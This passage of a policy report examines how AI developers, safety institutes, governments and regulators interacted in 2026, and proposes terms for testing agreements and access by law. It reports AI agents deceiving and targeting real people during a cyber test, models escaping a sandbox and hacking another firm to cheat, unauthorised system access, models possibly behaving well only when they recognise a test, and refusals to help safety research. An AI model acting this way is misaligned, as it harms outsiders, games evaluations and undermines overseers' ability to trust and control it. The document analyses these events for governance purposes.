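Ofcom could test Grok without X's help, but an AI safety institute needs the developer's permission to examine a model before release. Since 2023 the leading developers, including Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini), have mostly given permission. None of them is known to have publicly attacked the British or the American institute. Both institutes still suffered serious setbacks in 2026. AISI, the British one, went without early access to important new models for several weeks because the US government had intervened, and the American one stopped publishing its results for unexplained reasons.

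### Testing by agreement

Developers let AISI switch off the filters that block dangerous requests in their commercial products, so that it can measure what a model could do without them.

Some of the published results are unflattering. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed cases of sabotage, but two Anthropic models, one of them an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to help with the research. Anthropic kept giving AISI its models before release until September 2026, so the institute did not lose access because of this finding.

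Private evaluators also depend on developers' consent. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, the American non-profit METR (2026) assessed how well the model could do AI research. METR had access to the model for ten business days, but it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR took no payment. It drafted a summary, which Anthropic could edit, and approved the final text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, cites METR's findings as consistent with the company's own low estimate of the risk from this ability.

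METR states these terms at the top of its summary, so readers can take them into account. The terms are nearly the reverse of the NTSB's party agreement, under which the NTSB controls what a manufacturer says about an investigation. Here, Anthropic could edit what its evaluator said about the model, and readers cannot see what it changed. Such terms also make public disputes less likely, because the two sides can settle their differences before publication. The lack of public conflict between developers and evaluators is therefore weak evidence that they agree.

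An evaluator can still publish criticism of a developer with that developer's consent. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reports gaps in how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents. OpenAI had let outside researchers look for these gaps.

### AISI's failed test and the developers' response

AISI's most damaging published finding about a developer came from a test that went wrong. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise in July 2026 in which AI agents, models that work through a task on their own, took deceptive and potentially harmful actions against real people outside the test. AISI discovered this on 28 July, stopped the exercise within about an hour and published the report on 4 August. AISI found no evidence of real harm.

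| Model | Developer | Test runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| Five other models | | 44 | 0 |

The comparison was embarrassing for Anthropic, although the percentages are rough. Some agents found and reused what earlier agents had left, so the runs were not fully independent.

AISI also criticised itself. It had given the agents open access to the internet and switched off the developers' filters. Mistakes in some of its instructions made the task look impossible within the rules, and it had no system for watching the agents as they worked. AISI conceded that it had judged these risks acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

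Neither company used these admissions to discredit the institute, though either could have. Liu and Gold report in *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident* that Anthropic stressed that AISI had tested the models under "deliberately permissive conditions" and had set no specific limits on their use of the internet, but also said it was working closely with the institute. OpenAI promised to help the industry run dangerous tests more safely. Anthropic's statement was somewhat defensive, but it did not dispute the findings, and AISI's own report had made the same points about the conditions. Because AISI had admitted its mistakes first, the companies had little left to reveal. The Dutch regulator that announced its own error may have benefited in the same way.

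On 23 October Anthropic and AISI published separate analyses of the incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) repeats that Mythos 5 exceeded the test's scope in 9 of 43 runs and that this affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026), which had already tightened its security, examined how far the model's own failings had contributed to the incident.

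*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a technical report by AISI's researchers (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), describes simulated versions of the test in which the model often decided, for bad reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of a simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. These results weaken the defence that the model thought nobody real was involved. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though less often.

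Anthropic and AISI agree that newer models behave much better in such tests but disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped. AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were careful because they recognised the test. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the first explanation, and the second makes AISI's work look more necessary.

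The disagreement matters because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass every test and still be dangerous. Anthropic and AISI have handled it roughly as Dewatripont and Tirole's theory recommends. Each side published its evidence, and neither questioned the other's motives. AISI also planned an independent review by METR, though METR depends on developers for access.

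### The request to keep new models from Britain

On 1 September, four weeks after AISI's report, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected customers without first letting AISI test it. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, and that similar American organisations had received access. Most of the evidence points to the US government as the cause, although the timing makes it look like retaliation for an embarrassing report.

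The government began deciding who could use the strongest American models in June, when it temporarily barred foreigners from using Mythos 5 and a related model. Later that month, OpenAI restricted a release at the administration's request. Hours afterwards, Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, wrote that by mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could have new models.

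On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An American official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". If so, the policy probably applied to Mythos 5.1, though the official gave no starting date. When Anthropic announced that model, it said it was coordinating with the government to widen access to international partners.

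The request also covered OpenAI, although OpenAI's model had caused far less trouble in AISI's test. Anthropic continued to investigate the July incident and published its analysis alongside AISI's. Both facts make it less likely that Anthropic was punishing AISI. Anthropic may still have welcomed a reason to keep AISI away from its next model, but there is no evidence that it did.

Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the American government wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. This was reasonable, since a model that is good at finding security flaws can do the most damage before anyone has fixed them. AISI's test environment had also just failed to keep agents away from outsiders, though there is no report that the White House cited that failure. But AISI had years of experience with unreleased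 models, and keeping it out removed an independent check on the models that worried American officials.

Most accounts describe the instruction as a request, but Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, calls it an order. The legal difference probably mattered less than it sounds. American testing before release is officially voluntary for developers, according to Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside*. But Anthropic had seen in June that the government could cut it off from foreign customers, so it had good reason to comply.

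The US administration had reversed its position by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher attributes the reversal to private lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri counted 17 days without access, which matches the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. AISI went without access to Anthropic's models for longer, because it had already missed Mythos 5.1, which came out 40 days before the reversal. On 22 September, Anthropic had also launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI would not get to test the companies' new models. METR's work on Mythos 5.1 only partly substituted for AISI's testing, because it assessed the model's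 ability to do AI research and not its use in cyberattacks.

Losing access did not visibly make the British government gentler with developers. Narayan planned to say on 12 October, the day after the Telegraph's report, that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves. AISI published its critical analysis of Mythos 5 eleven days later.

AISI lost its access even though no developer had attacked it and it had good relations with developers. Legal powers might not have protected its access either. If British law had required Anthropic to hand over Mythos 5.1, the company would have faced conflicting demands from the British and US governments, and its offices, staff and most important regulators are in the United States. The dispute ended because one government persuaded the other.

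### The US centre stops publishing

The American centre was also weakened in 2026 without a public fight with a developer. ABC News reported that members of Congress began asking in August why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing safety reports on particular AI systems. The White House did not answer the outlet's specific questions about the centre. The centre had little leadership to defend its independence. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

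In November two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that the centre's staff had begun reporting informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, because a better-funded centre could test more models and still publish nothing.

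There is no sign that any developer wanted the centre silenced. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. In September President Trump asked the leading developers to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact, but the administration has not explained how it will check whether they do. The centre would be an obvious choice to do the checking, provided it could publish its findings.

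The American centre's silence also makes it harder to measure the effects of conflict by counting an evaluator's critical findings. The centre's count fell to zero without a public dispute, but a researcher who had only the count might conclude that a developer had intimidated the centre into silence.

The number of published reports is also a poor guide to what developers tell the government. On the day AISI disclosed its incident, AI companies were at the White House to discuss a plan for the government to review their most advanced models before release. Officials may therefore have been learning more about new models while the public learned less. Other developers also cannot learn from a finding that the centre does not publish, whereas employers in Johnson's OSHA study improved after reading about a neighbour's violations.

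### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic fought publicly with the Pentagon over a contract that barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon wanted the company to relax these terms, and months of negotiations failed. In March 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security under two different laws, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). He also ordered military contractors not to do business with the company, and President Trump banned it across the government. Anthropic sued and said the designation had cost it billions of dollars and damaged its reputation shortly before it planned to sell shares to the public.

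The Pentagon argued that Anthropic's restrictions could make the model stop unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. This concern had some factual basis. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that Claude's built-in restrictions had blocked tasks for government users more than once, and that the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an operation then under way overseas. Trump and Hegseth also publicly accused the company of endangering American lives for the sake of ideology.

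Anthropic denied this. It said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. It also argued that the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety.

The courts have disagreed about the government's motive.

| | Federal judge in San Francisco, August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Why the government acted | To retaliate for Anthropic's views | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
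| Designation | Struck down under one law | Upheld under the other, by two votes to one |
| Wider measures | Blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors | Not part of the ruling |

Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that the San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security. The appeals court's majority thought that the Pentagon had ample grounds to see a risk in continuing to use Claude in its systems, and that the president and the defence secretary should weigh that risk. The majority also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to object.

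Both rulings can stand for now because they concern different laws. The military and its contractors still may not use Claude, but contractors may do other business with Anthropic. The measures before each court differed in scope, which may partly explain the disagreement about motive. The appeals court was reviewing the military's removal of Claude from its own systems, an ordinary step for a customer that dislikes a supplier's terms. Lin was also reviewing a ban on use by every other agency and an order against any dealings between Anthropic and military contractors, which a disagreement over military contract terms explains less well. Anthropic was considering asking the full appeals court to review the September ruling.

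In this dispute the Pentagon was a customer that wanted the developer to remove safeguards, not a safety body checking whether Claude was safe for the public. The case therefore gives no direct evidence of what happens when a developer attacks an institute that tests its models.

Anthropic's dispute with the government could affect safety bodies indirectly, because a company that has lost billions of dollars in one such dispute has more reason to give way in the next. The White House's request to bypass AISI became public the day before the appeals court ruled. However, there is no evidence that the lawsuit influenced Anthropic's answer, and the White House made the same request of OpenAI, which was not involved in the case. Other developers may also have concluded that publicly insisting on a safety limit is expensive. That would be bad for safety, but it would not settle whether companies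 should quarrel with their evaluators.

### Test incidents and official inquiries

AISI's failed exercise was one of several that summer in which models harmed or threatened outsiders. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and hacked into another company's systems to cheat on a test. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), a commentary from the American think tank CNAS, calls it the first publicly known incident of its kind. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests.

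Anthropic added a fourth case on 9 September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search, of about 141,000 test transcripts, had missed some tests with internet access. Staff noticed the omission in August while preparing transcripts for METR. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Sharing records with an outside evaluator thus exposed a mistake in the company's investigation before METR reported anything. Anthropic also raised its published estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, from "very low" to "low", partly because of what such incidents had revealed.

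In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry begun that summer. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026).

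The European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December relayed by Reuters. The Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It had reportedly already asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers think a research exemption puts these tests outside the EU's AI Act, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). If the companies made that argument in court, it would be an ordinary dispute over a statute and need not damage their relations with the Commission.

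The sequence of events makes it look as though regulators penalised the two companies for being candid. A developer that cares only about penalties, and thinks outsiders are unlikely to discover an incident, will report it only if doing so greatly reduces the penalty. Neither the FTC nor the Commission has announced any reduction for developers that come forward.

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the incidents anyway, so they must have had other reasons. Anthropic told every affected organisation, which would have made the incidents hard to keep secret. It also made its first disclosure soon after OpenAI's, when silence would have looked worse if the facts had come out later. An outside evaluator might have found the fourth case in the records.

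Neither inquiry has led to a penalty so far, but Anthropic has said that the FTC's inquiry could itself bring significant costs and force changes in how it designs its models. Still, AI agents had entered real companies' systems without permission, and a regulator could hardly ignore that just because the developers had admitted it. The FTC also sent demands to people at other AI companies, which suggests that it was not pursuing only the developers that had admitted incidents.

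A proper test would compare these two companies with developers that had similar incidents and kept quiet, but nobody outside those developers knows who they are. Regulators' decisions will provide some evidence. If the FTC or the Commission treats disclosure as a reason for leniency and explains how much it counted, other developers will have more reason to disclose incidents. If it builds its whole case on the companies' own reports and gives them no credit for reporting, the companies' lawyers will probably advise them to write less about future incidents.

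The companies were still sharing information about incidents in late October. Anthropic published its analysis of the AISI incident about a week after the FTC confirmed the subpoenas, although this carried less risk for the company because AISI had already made the basic facts public. Stronger evidence of continued openness would be a developer disclosing a new incident that no outsider knew about.

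President Trump's new AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. The Dutch aviation interviews suggest that a duty alone may not produce full reports. Denmark, by contrast, paired its reporting duty with immunity and confidentiality.

### Which of these events involved a public contest

| Event in 2026 | Who put pressure on whom | Relevance to public contests with safety bodies |
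|---|---|---|
| AISI's report on its failed test | Nobody, openly | High: developers accepted an embarrassing finding and kept cooperating |
| New models withheld from AISI | The US government on developers | Indirect: access by agreement ended without a contest |
| The US centre's silence | Unknown | Low until someone explains it |
| Pentagon designation | A customer on a supplier | Low: no safety body took part |
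| FTC and EU inquiries | Regulators on developers | High for information sharing, but with no outcome yet |

The lack of public conflict between developers and institutes may have causes other than goodwill. An institute's finding carries no fine and cannot stop a release, so a developer gains little by fighting it in public. A developer that dislikes its evaluator can also quietly give it less information or less time with the next model. And a respected evaluator helps a company convince customers and politicians that its models are safe.

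All three would change if an institute gained the power to delay a release. A developer could then lose months of sales over a bad result, as a drug company can in a dispute with the FDA, and would have more reason to challenge the test, the testers or the law behind them. The friendly relations of 2023 to 2026 are therefore a poor guide to how developers would treat a stronger institute. Their conduct towards the FTC and the Commission, which can punish them, should be a better guide.

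## Terms of cooperation that AI safety institutes could adopt

The best time for developers and AI safety institutes to agree on the terms of testing is before a test produces an embarrassing result. They can decide in advance who may publish such a result, how long the developer has to respond, and what happens if either side goes public too early. An institute can write some terms into its next agreement, but others, such as a right to examine a model, require legislation.

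### Promises that outsiders can check

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, including testing models before release and sharing information about risks with governments. Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company on 30 yes-or-no questions, using evidence the company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. On protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, the companies averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

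These scores measure disclosure. A company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it scores zero, even though it has a decent security reason for its silence. The study therefore shows that outsiders often could not tell whether companies kept their word, but not that companies broke it. Wang and colleagues blame the scheme's vague wording and lack of monitoring. They recommend precise commitments that fit each company's business and that the public can verify, for instance through a report six months later.

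A testing agreement could set terms specific enough to check. A promise of "early access to major models" is too vague for anyone to show that a developer broke it. A developer could instead promise to provide the release version at least 15 working days before launch, and the institute could publish the date it received each model. Those dates would reveal nothing about the findings, but they would show whether a developer had cut an institute's testing time after a bad report. Developers might treat the minimum as a maximum, or refuse to sign such exact terms because they often change models until the last week.

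### A right to publish and a time to reply

An institute could ask for stronger terms than METR had for Mythos 5.1: the right to publish any finding after the developer has had a fixed period, say 14 days, to respond. The institute would publish the developer's response unedited alongside the report. This would give the developer a prompt public hearing, which the air traffic controllers' union had to hold a press conference to get in 2009. The deadline would also stop a developer from suppressing a finding by delaying its comments indefinitely.

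A report on a weak safeguard can teach people how to get past it. Security researchers have the same problem with software flaws, and often give the maker 90 days to repair one before they publish. That wait would be too long for AI, given that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 three weeks apart. An institute could instead report sooner that a safeguard failed and withhold the method. But a developer may be less willing to give access to its models if an evaluator can publish without the developer's consent.

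No developer is known to have wanted the American centre to stop publishing in 2026, so even a signed agreement with developers would not have kept it publishing. A statute could protect an institute from its own government by letting the director decide whether to publish, and by requiring a public notice whenever ministers withhold a report on national security grounds.

### Penalties short of expulsion

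A reply period gives the developer time to publish its own account first. The NTSB discourages this by threatening expulsion in its party agreements, but an institute that expelled a developer would end its own test. It needs penalties that deter the developer without ending the institute's access.

If a developer committed a minor breach of the terms, the institute could publish a correction. If the breach was serious, it could end the reply period and publish its findings immediately. If the developer breached the terms again, the institute could stop showing it drafts while still holding it to its other duties, much as the NTSB did with Boeing. The institute would complain to a minister or regulator only as a last resort.

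The developer can still leave a voluntary agreement, so these penalties work only if it values the test. It may well value it, since Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through its tests of unreleased models. But a large developer can have its own testers do some of that work, and silence hurts the developer because refusing to comment makes people trust a company less. A developer would accept two weeks of silence followed by a published reply much more readily than the year or more of silence that the NTSB asks for. The developer should also be free to warn its customers of a danger at any time.

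### The free-speech objection

In a quiet period, a government body asks a company not to speak about the government's own work. For more than fifty years, starting in 1972, the SEC similarly refused to settle a case that carried a sanction unless the defendant promised not to deny the charges in public. The defendant did not have to admit the charges and could still dispute them in lawsuits that did not involve the SEC. If a defendant broke the promise, the agency could ask a court to reopen the case and then try to prove the charges. According to the SEC's *Rescission of Policy Regarding Denials in Settlements of Enforcement Actions* (2026), the agency knew of no case in which it had done so.

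Critics called this the gag rule. Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner, described it as a "plain prior restraint", meaning a ban on speech before it occurs, according to the law firm Troutman. Two federal appeals courts nevertheless upheld it. According to the SEC's *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition* (2026), the more recent ruling, from August 2025, held that people may waive constitutional rights in a settlement and that this waiver was closely tied to a legitimate aim, since the agency wanted the chance to prove its charges if a defendant denied them. But the judges said that silencing defendants to promote public confidence in the agency would be an improper aim, and they left room for challenges to particular agreements. Two judges on another appeals court had questioned the rule in 2022.

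The SEC repealed the rule in May 2026 and said it would not enforce promises that defendants had already made. Bloomberg Government's *SEC ‘Gag Rule’ Cancelation Removes a Settlement Bargaining Chip* (2026) points out that the SEC gave policy reasons and did not address the constitutional arguments. The SEC thought that later denials might do very little harm, whereas the rule could make the agency appear to be shielding itself from criticism. Most federal agencies settled cases without such a rule, and social media had blurred the line between public and private statements. The ABA Journal reported that the Supreme Court then declined, without comment, to hear the challenge. The New Civil Liberties Alliance (2026), which brought the case, dates the refusal to 29 June and adds that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission has dropped a similar rule. The rulings in the SEC's favour therefore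 stand, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether such a rule is constitutional.

A narrow quiet period in an agreement with the American centre would probably survive a legal challenge. It should cover only unpublished test results, end when the report appears, and leave the developer free to deny the finding in its reply. A broad ban on criticism is riskier. In 2019 an appeals court refused to enforce a settlement with the city of Baltimore that barred any discussion of the case with the media. The SEC distinguished its own settlement rule from that ban on the grounds that the city could enforce the ban by itself and claim money for a breach.

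The First Amendment does not bind AISI, but the SEC's worry about appearances applies in any country. The SEC also never used its only remedy, which was to reopen an old case, and the evidence in such a case gets weaker every year. This is another reason to prefer small penalties that an institute would actually impose.

### Access by law

Terms in an agreement last only as long as the developer wants to renew it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes legal duties that grow in stages. Developers would first have to hand over the results of their own safety tests. Independent testers such as the institutes would later get structured access to the model, perhaps including its weights, and a regulator could eventually refuse to let a developer release it. Governments would enforce these duties by letting only participating companies accumulate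 the most advanced chips. This method suits the United States much better than Britain, because the United States already controls exports of such chips.

On 6 December 2026 the British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to have models independently tested before release. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could* (Constantin, 2026) reports his fear that Britain would lose access to the most advanced models. Officials also worried that a new regulator could lead AISI to lose its early access. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes Reynolds as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks go away. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee that listed Britain's ten gaps, argues that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in the country.

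Some evidence supports Reynolds's fear. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. Smith blames regulation, but Britain had no law on frontier AI, so the four-point gap between the UK and the EU is a better, though still rough, guide to what a law like the EU's might add. Voluntary access has also failed, as AISI found in September 2026.

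Byrne's approach depends on how much developers want British customers. Uber and X supplied information to regulators in countries where they had business to lose, and Clearview largely did not. A duty tied to sales would not get AISI any information from a developer that stayed out of Britain. It also would not cover a model that a developer uses only internally, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee counts as a separate gap.

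In October, the government had itself sought a power to compel developers, through an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In Smith's account, it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and impose sanctions on those that refused. A developer could fall under the bill because an energy company or data centre used its model. Smith objects that the government introduced such a broad power at the last stage for amendments, leaving Parliament little time to examine it. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a more modest aim of finding out how AI-related security incidents happen and stopping them from recurring, with detailed rules and a consultation to follow. This power would be more useful after an incident than before a release, so it is compatible with what Reynolds said. The amendment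 still suggests that ministers do not expect every legal demand to drive developers away.

### Keeping the tester apart from the punisher

A developer that must hand over a model will want to know who else sees the results. In Belfield's scheme, the institutes test models and a regulator decides whether they can be released. Separating these jobs is not enough if companies expect the institute to pass on what they tell it, as they expected CISA to do. An institute could promise to give a regulator its conclusions but withhold transcripts, drafts and engineers' remarks, except in cases of imminent danger or deliberate concealment.

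The regulator would then have to repeat some of the tests, which takes time when a dangerous model is already on sale. If the model hurt somebody, the public would also ask why one part of the government had known more than another. A bigger difficulty in Britain is that no regulator can stop the release of a frontier model, so even a fully separate institute would have nobody to send a serious finding to.

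### What one institute may tell another

Developers also worry about who will see their secrets once an institute has them. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, considers what the British and American institutes should pass to their counterparts abroad. Thurnherr sorts information into three tiers, based mainly on whether it is proprietary and whether a leak would help someone build more capable models or misuse existing ones.

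| Tier | Examples | Default |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Testing standards, testing software, definitions of an incident | Share with all institutes |
| "Gray area" | Detailed test methods, risk forecasts, results published after a model's release | Decide case by case |
| "High trust" | Results before release, access to unreleased models, weights, reports of cyber incidents at developers | Do not share with the network, though perhaps with a close ally |

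Thurnherr warns that if an institute shares too widely, developers may withhold whatever the law does not require them to provide. An institute could include the tiers in its agreements so that developers know in advance what it would share. The top tier is the weak point, because results from before a release are the most commercially sensitive but are also the ones other governments could use to prepare for a dangerous model. A sensible exception would let the institute tell its counterparts that a serious safeguard had failed, without saying how.

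Governments may set different limits on information sharing. Alongside its October amendment, the British government proposed to limit international information sharing under the cyber bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence allies, Telecompaper reports. That would exclude Japan, Singapore and South Korea, which all belong to the international network of institutes.

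### Protected incident reports

Confidentiality is the only protection in Denmark's reporting law that an institute can offer by itself. It can promise not to reveal which engineer reported an incident, but it cannot promise that a prosecutor, the FTC or an employer won't take action against the engineer. A court may also order the institute to release the reports, as one ordered Comair to do. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists compulsory incident reporting and whistleblower protection as separate gaps in British law, and ideally one statute would fill both.

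The protection should cover individuals who report promptly, and exclude sabotage and deliberate concealment. Extending it to companies is harder to justify, because a developer could escape a penalty by reporting an incident the day before a newspaper exposed it, when the institute would have learned the same information from the newspaper. A reduced penalty for incidents that nobody else had discovered would avoid this, but a regulator would have to grant it.

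The institutes would also need to agree on what counts as an incident, including how much damage is enough and when an AI system has "caused" it. Thurnherr puts such definitions in the lowest-risk tier, so this work could start without a new law.

### Leaders and money

A fixed term of five or six years, with dismissal only for misconduct, would let an institute's director publish an unwelcome report without expecting to lose the job over it. Leaver found that electricity commissioners were tougher when they had longer terms, and the American centre lost two directors within months in 2026. A fixed term would not stop a director from leaving early, as the FAA's administrator did in 2025.

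A multi-year budget would help in the same way, because ministers could not easily punish an institute for a single report by cutting the next year's money. It would also help institutes keep staff. AISI pays less than private companies, so employees who doubt its future can easily leave for a developer. In the United States, the House bill to write the centre into law would at least make it harder for a president to abolish the centre.

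The objection to protecting a director from dismissal is that the director may be bad at the job or may start making policy. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee insists that decisions about acceptable risk belong to a government that answers to Parliament. An independent director is compatible with that if the independence covers what the institute finds and publishes, and ministers decide what to do about the findings.

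### A disputed safeguard under voluntary access

In an invented example, a developer plans to release a model in four weeks and gives an institute access to it. A filter is supposed to block help with cyberattacks. On day 5, the institute tells the developer privately that its testers got past the filter on 40% of the harmful tasks they tried. In the developer's own tests, the failure rate was 2.5%.

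A developer may report a 2.5% success rate and an institute about 40% for the same model. Both figures can be right if the developer counts successful attempts while the institute counts tasks with at least one success. If each attempt has a 2.5% chance of success, and the institute's testers make 20 independent attempts at each task, their chance of succeeding at least once on a task is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. The developer and the institute need to compare records to find out that they counted differently.

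Suppose a voluntary agreement lets a developer keep its records from the institute and bars the institute from publishing without the developer's consent. The developer then announces that its filter blocks 97.5% of attacks and that a government test reached a different result in unrealistic conditions. If the institute stays silent, the public hears only the developer's side. If it publishes anyway, the public learns the truth about this model, but the institute may lose access to the next one. The developer needs the prompts that beat the filter in order to repair it, but it can safely ignore a threat to withhold them, because withholding them would leave the public exposed to the flaw.

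The developer releases the model on day 28. The institute can then open ordinary accounts, repeat the test, as Ofcom did with Grok, and publish what it finds. By then the developer may have changed the filter, and the new result will not show who was right about the earlier one. Some months later the developer gives the institute three days with its next model instead of fifteen and blames a tight schedule, and nobody outside can tell whether this is retaliation.

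### The same dispute under a legal duty

One possible arrangement would require anyone selling a model in the country to give the institute the release version and their own test records 20 working days before release. The institute would have to publish its findings after giving the developer 14 days to reply, or at once if the developer discussed them publicly. It would still be unable to block the release.

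The institute has the developer's records when it sends its finding on day 5, so the two sides can work out the difference between counting attempts and counting tasks within days. If the developer goes public on day 10, the institute publishes its report the same day. If the developer waits, the report appears on day 19 with the developer's reply. In both cases readers learn that a single attack seldom works and that an attacker who keeps trying succeeds on two tasks in five, so the developer gains very little by speaking first.

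| Stage | Voluntary access | Access and publication by law |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | Developer can withhold the model, the final version or its test records | Developer can withhold the model only by not selling it in the country |
| After the finding | Developer can withhold its data; institute can withhold the successful prompts | Developer can withhold explanations that nobody asks for |
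| After the public denial | Developer can withhold consent to publish | Institute can withhold the prompts from the public, but not the finding |
| Next model | Developer can withhold it or cut the time, without giving a reason | Developer can withhold informal help; a foreign government can press it to hold the model back |

The developer can also resist by selling the model elsewhere first, or by suing and asking a judge to suspend its duty during the case. Its engineers may answer only written questions from the institute, with a lawyer in the room. If the White House asks the developer to withhold its next model from foreigners, the only strong response open to the institute's country would be to ban the model from sale, which would also hurt users in that country.

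A voluntary agreement could achieve part of this. The developer could agree in advance to share its test records and let the institute publish after 14 days, so the public would see both figures in this dispute too. Only a law could require the developer to hand over its next model.
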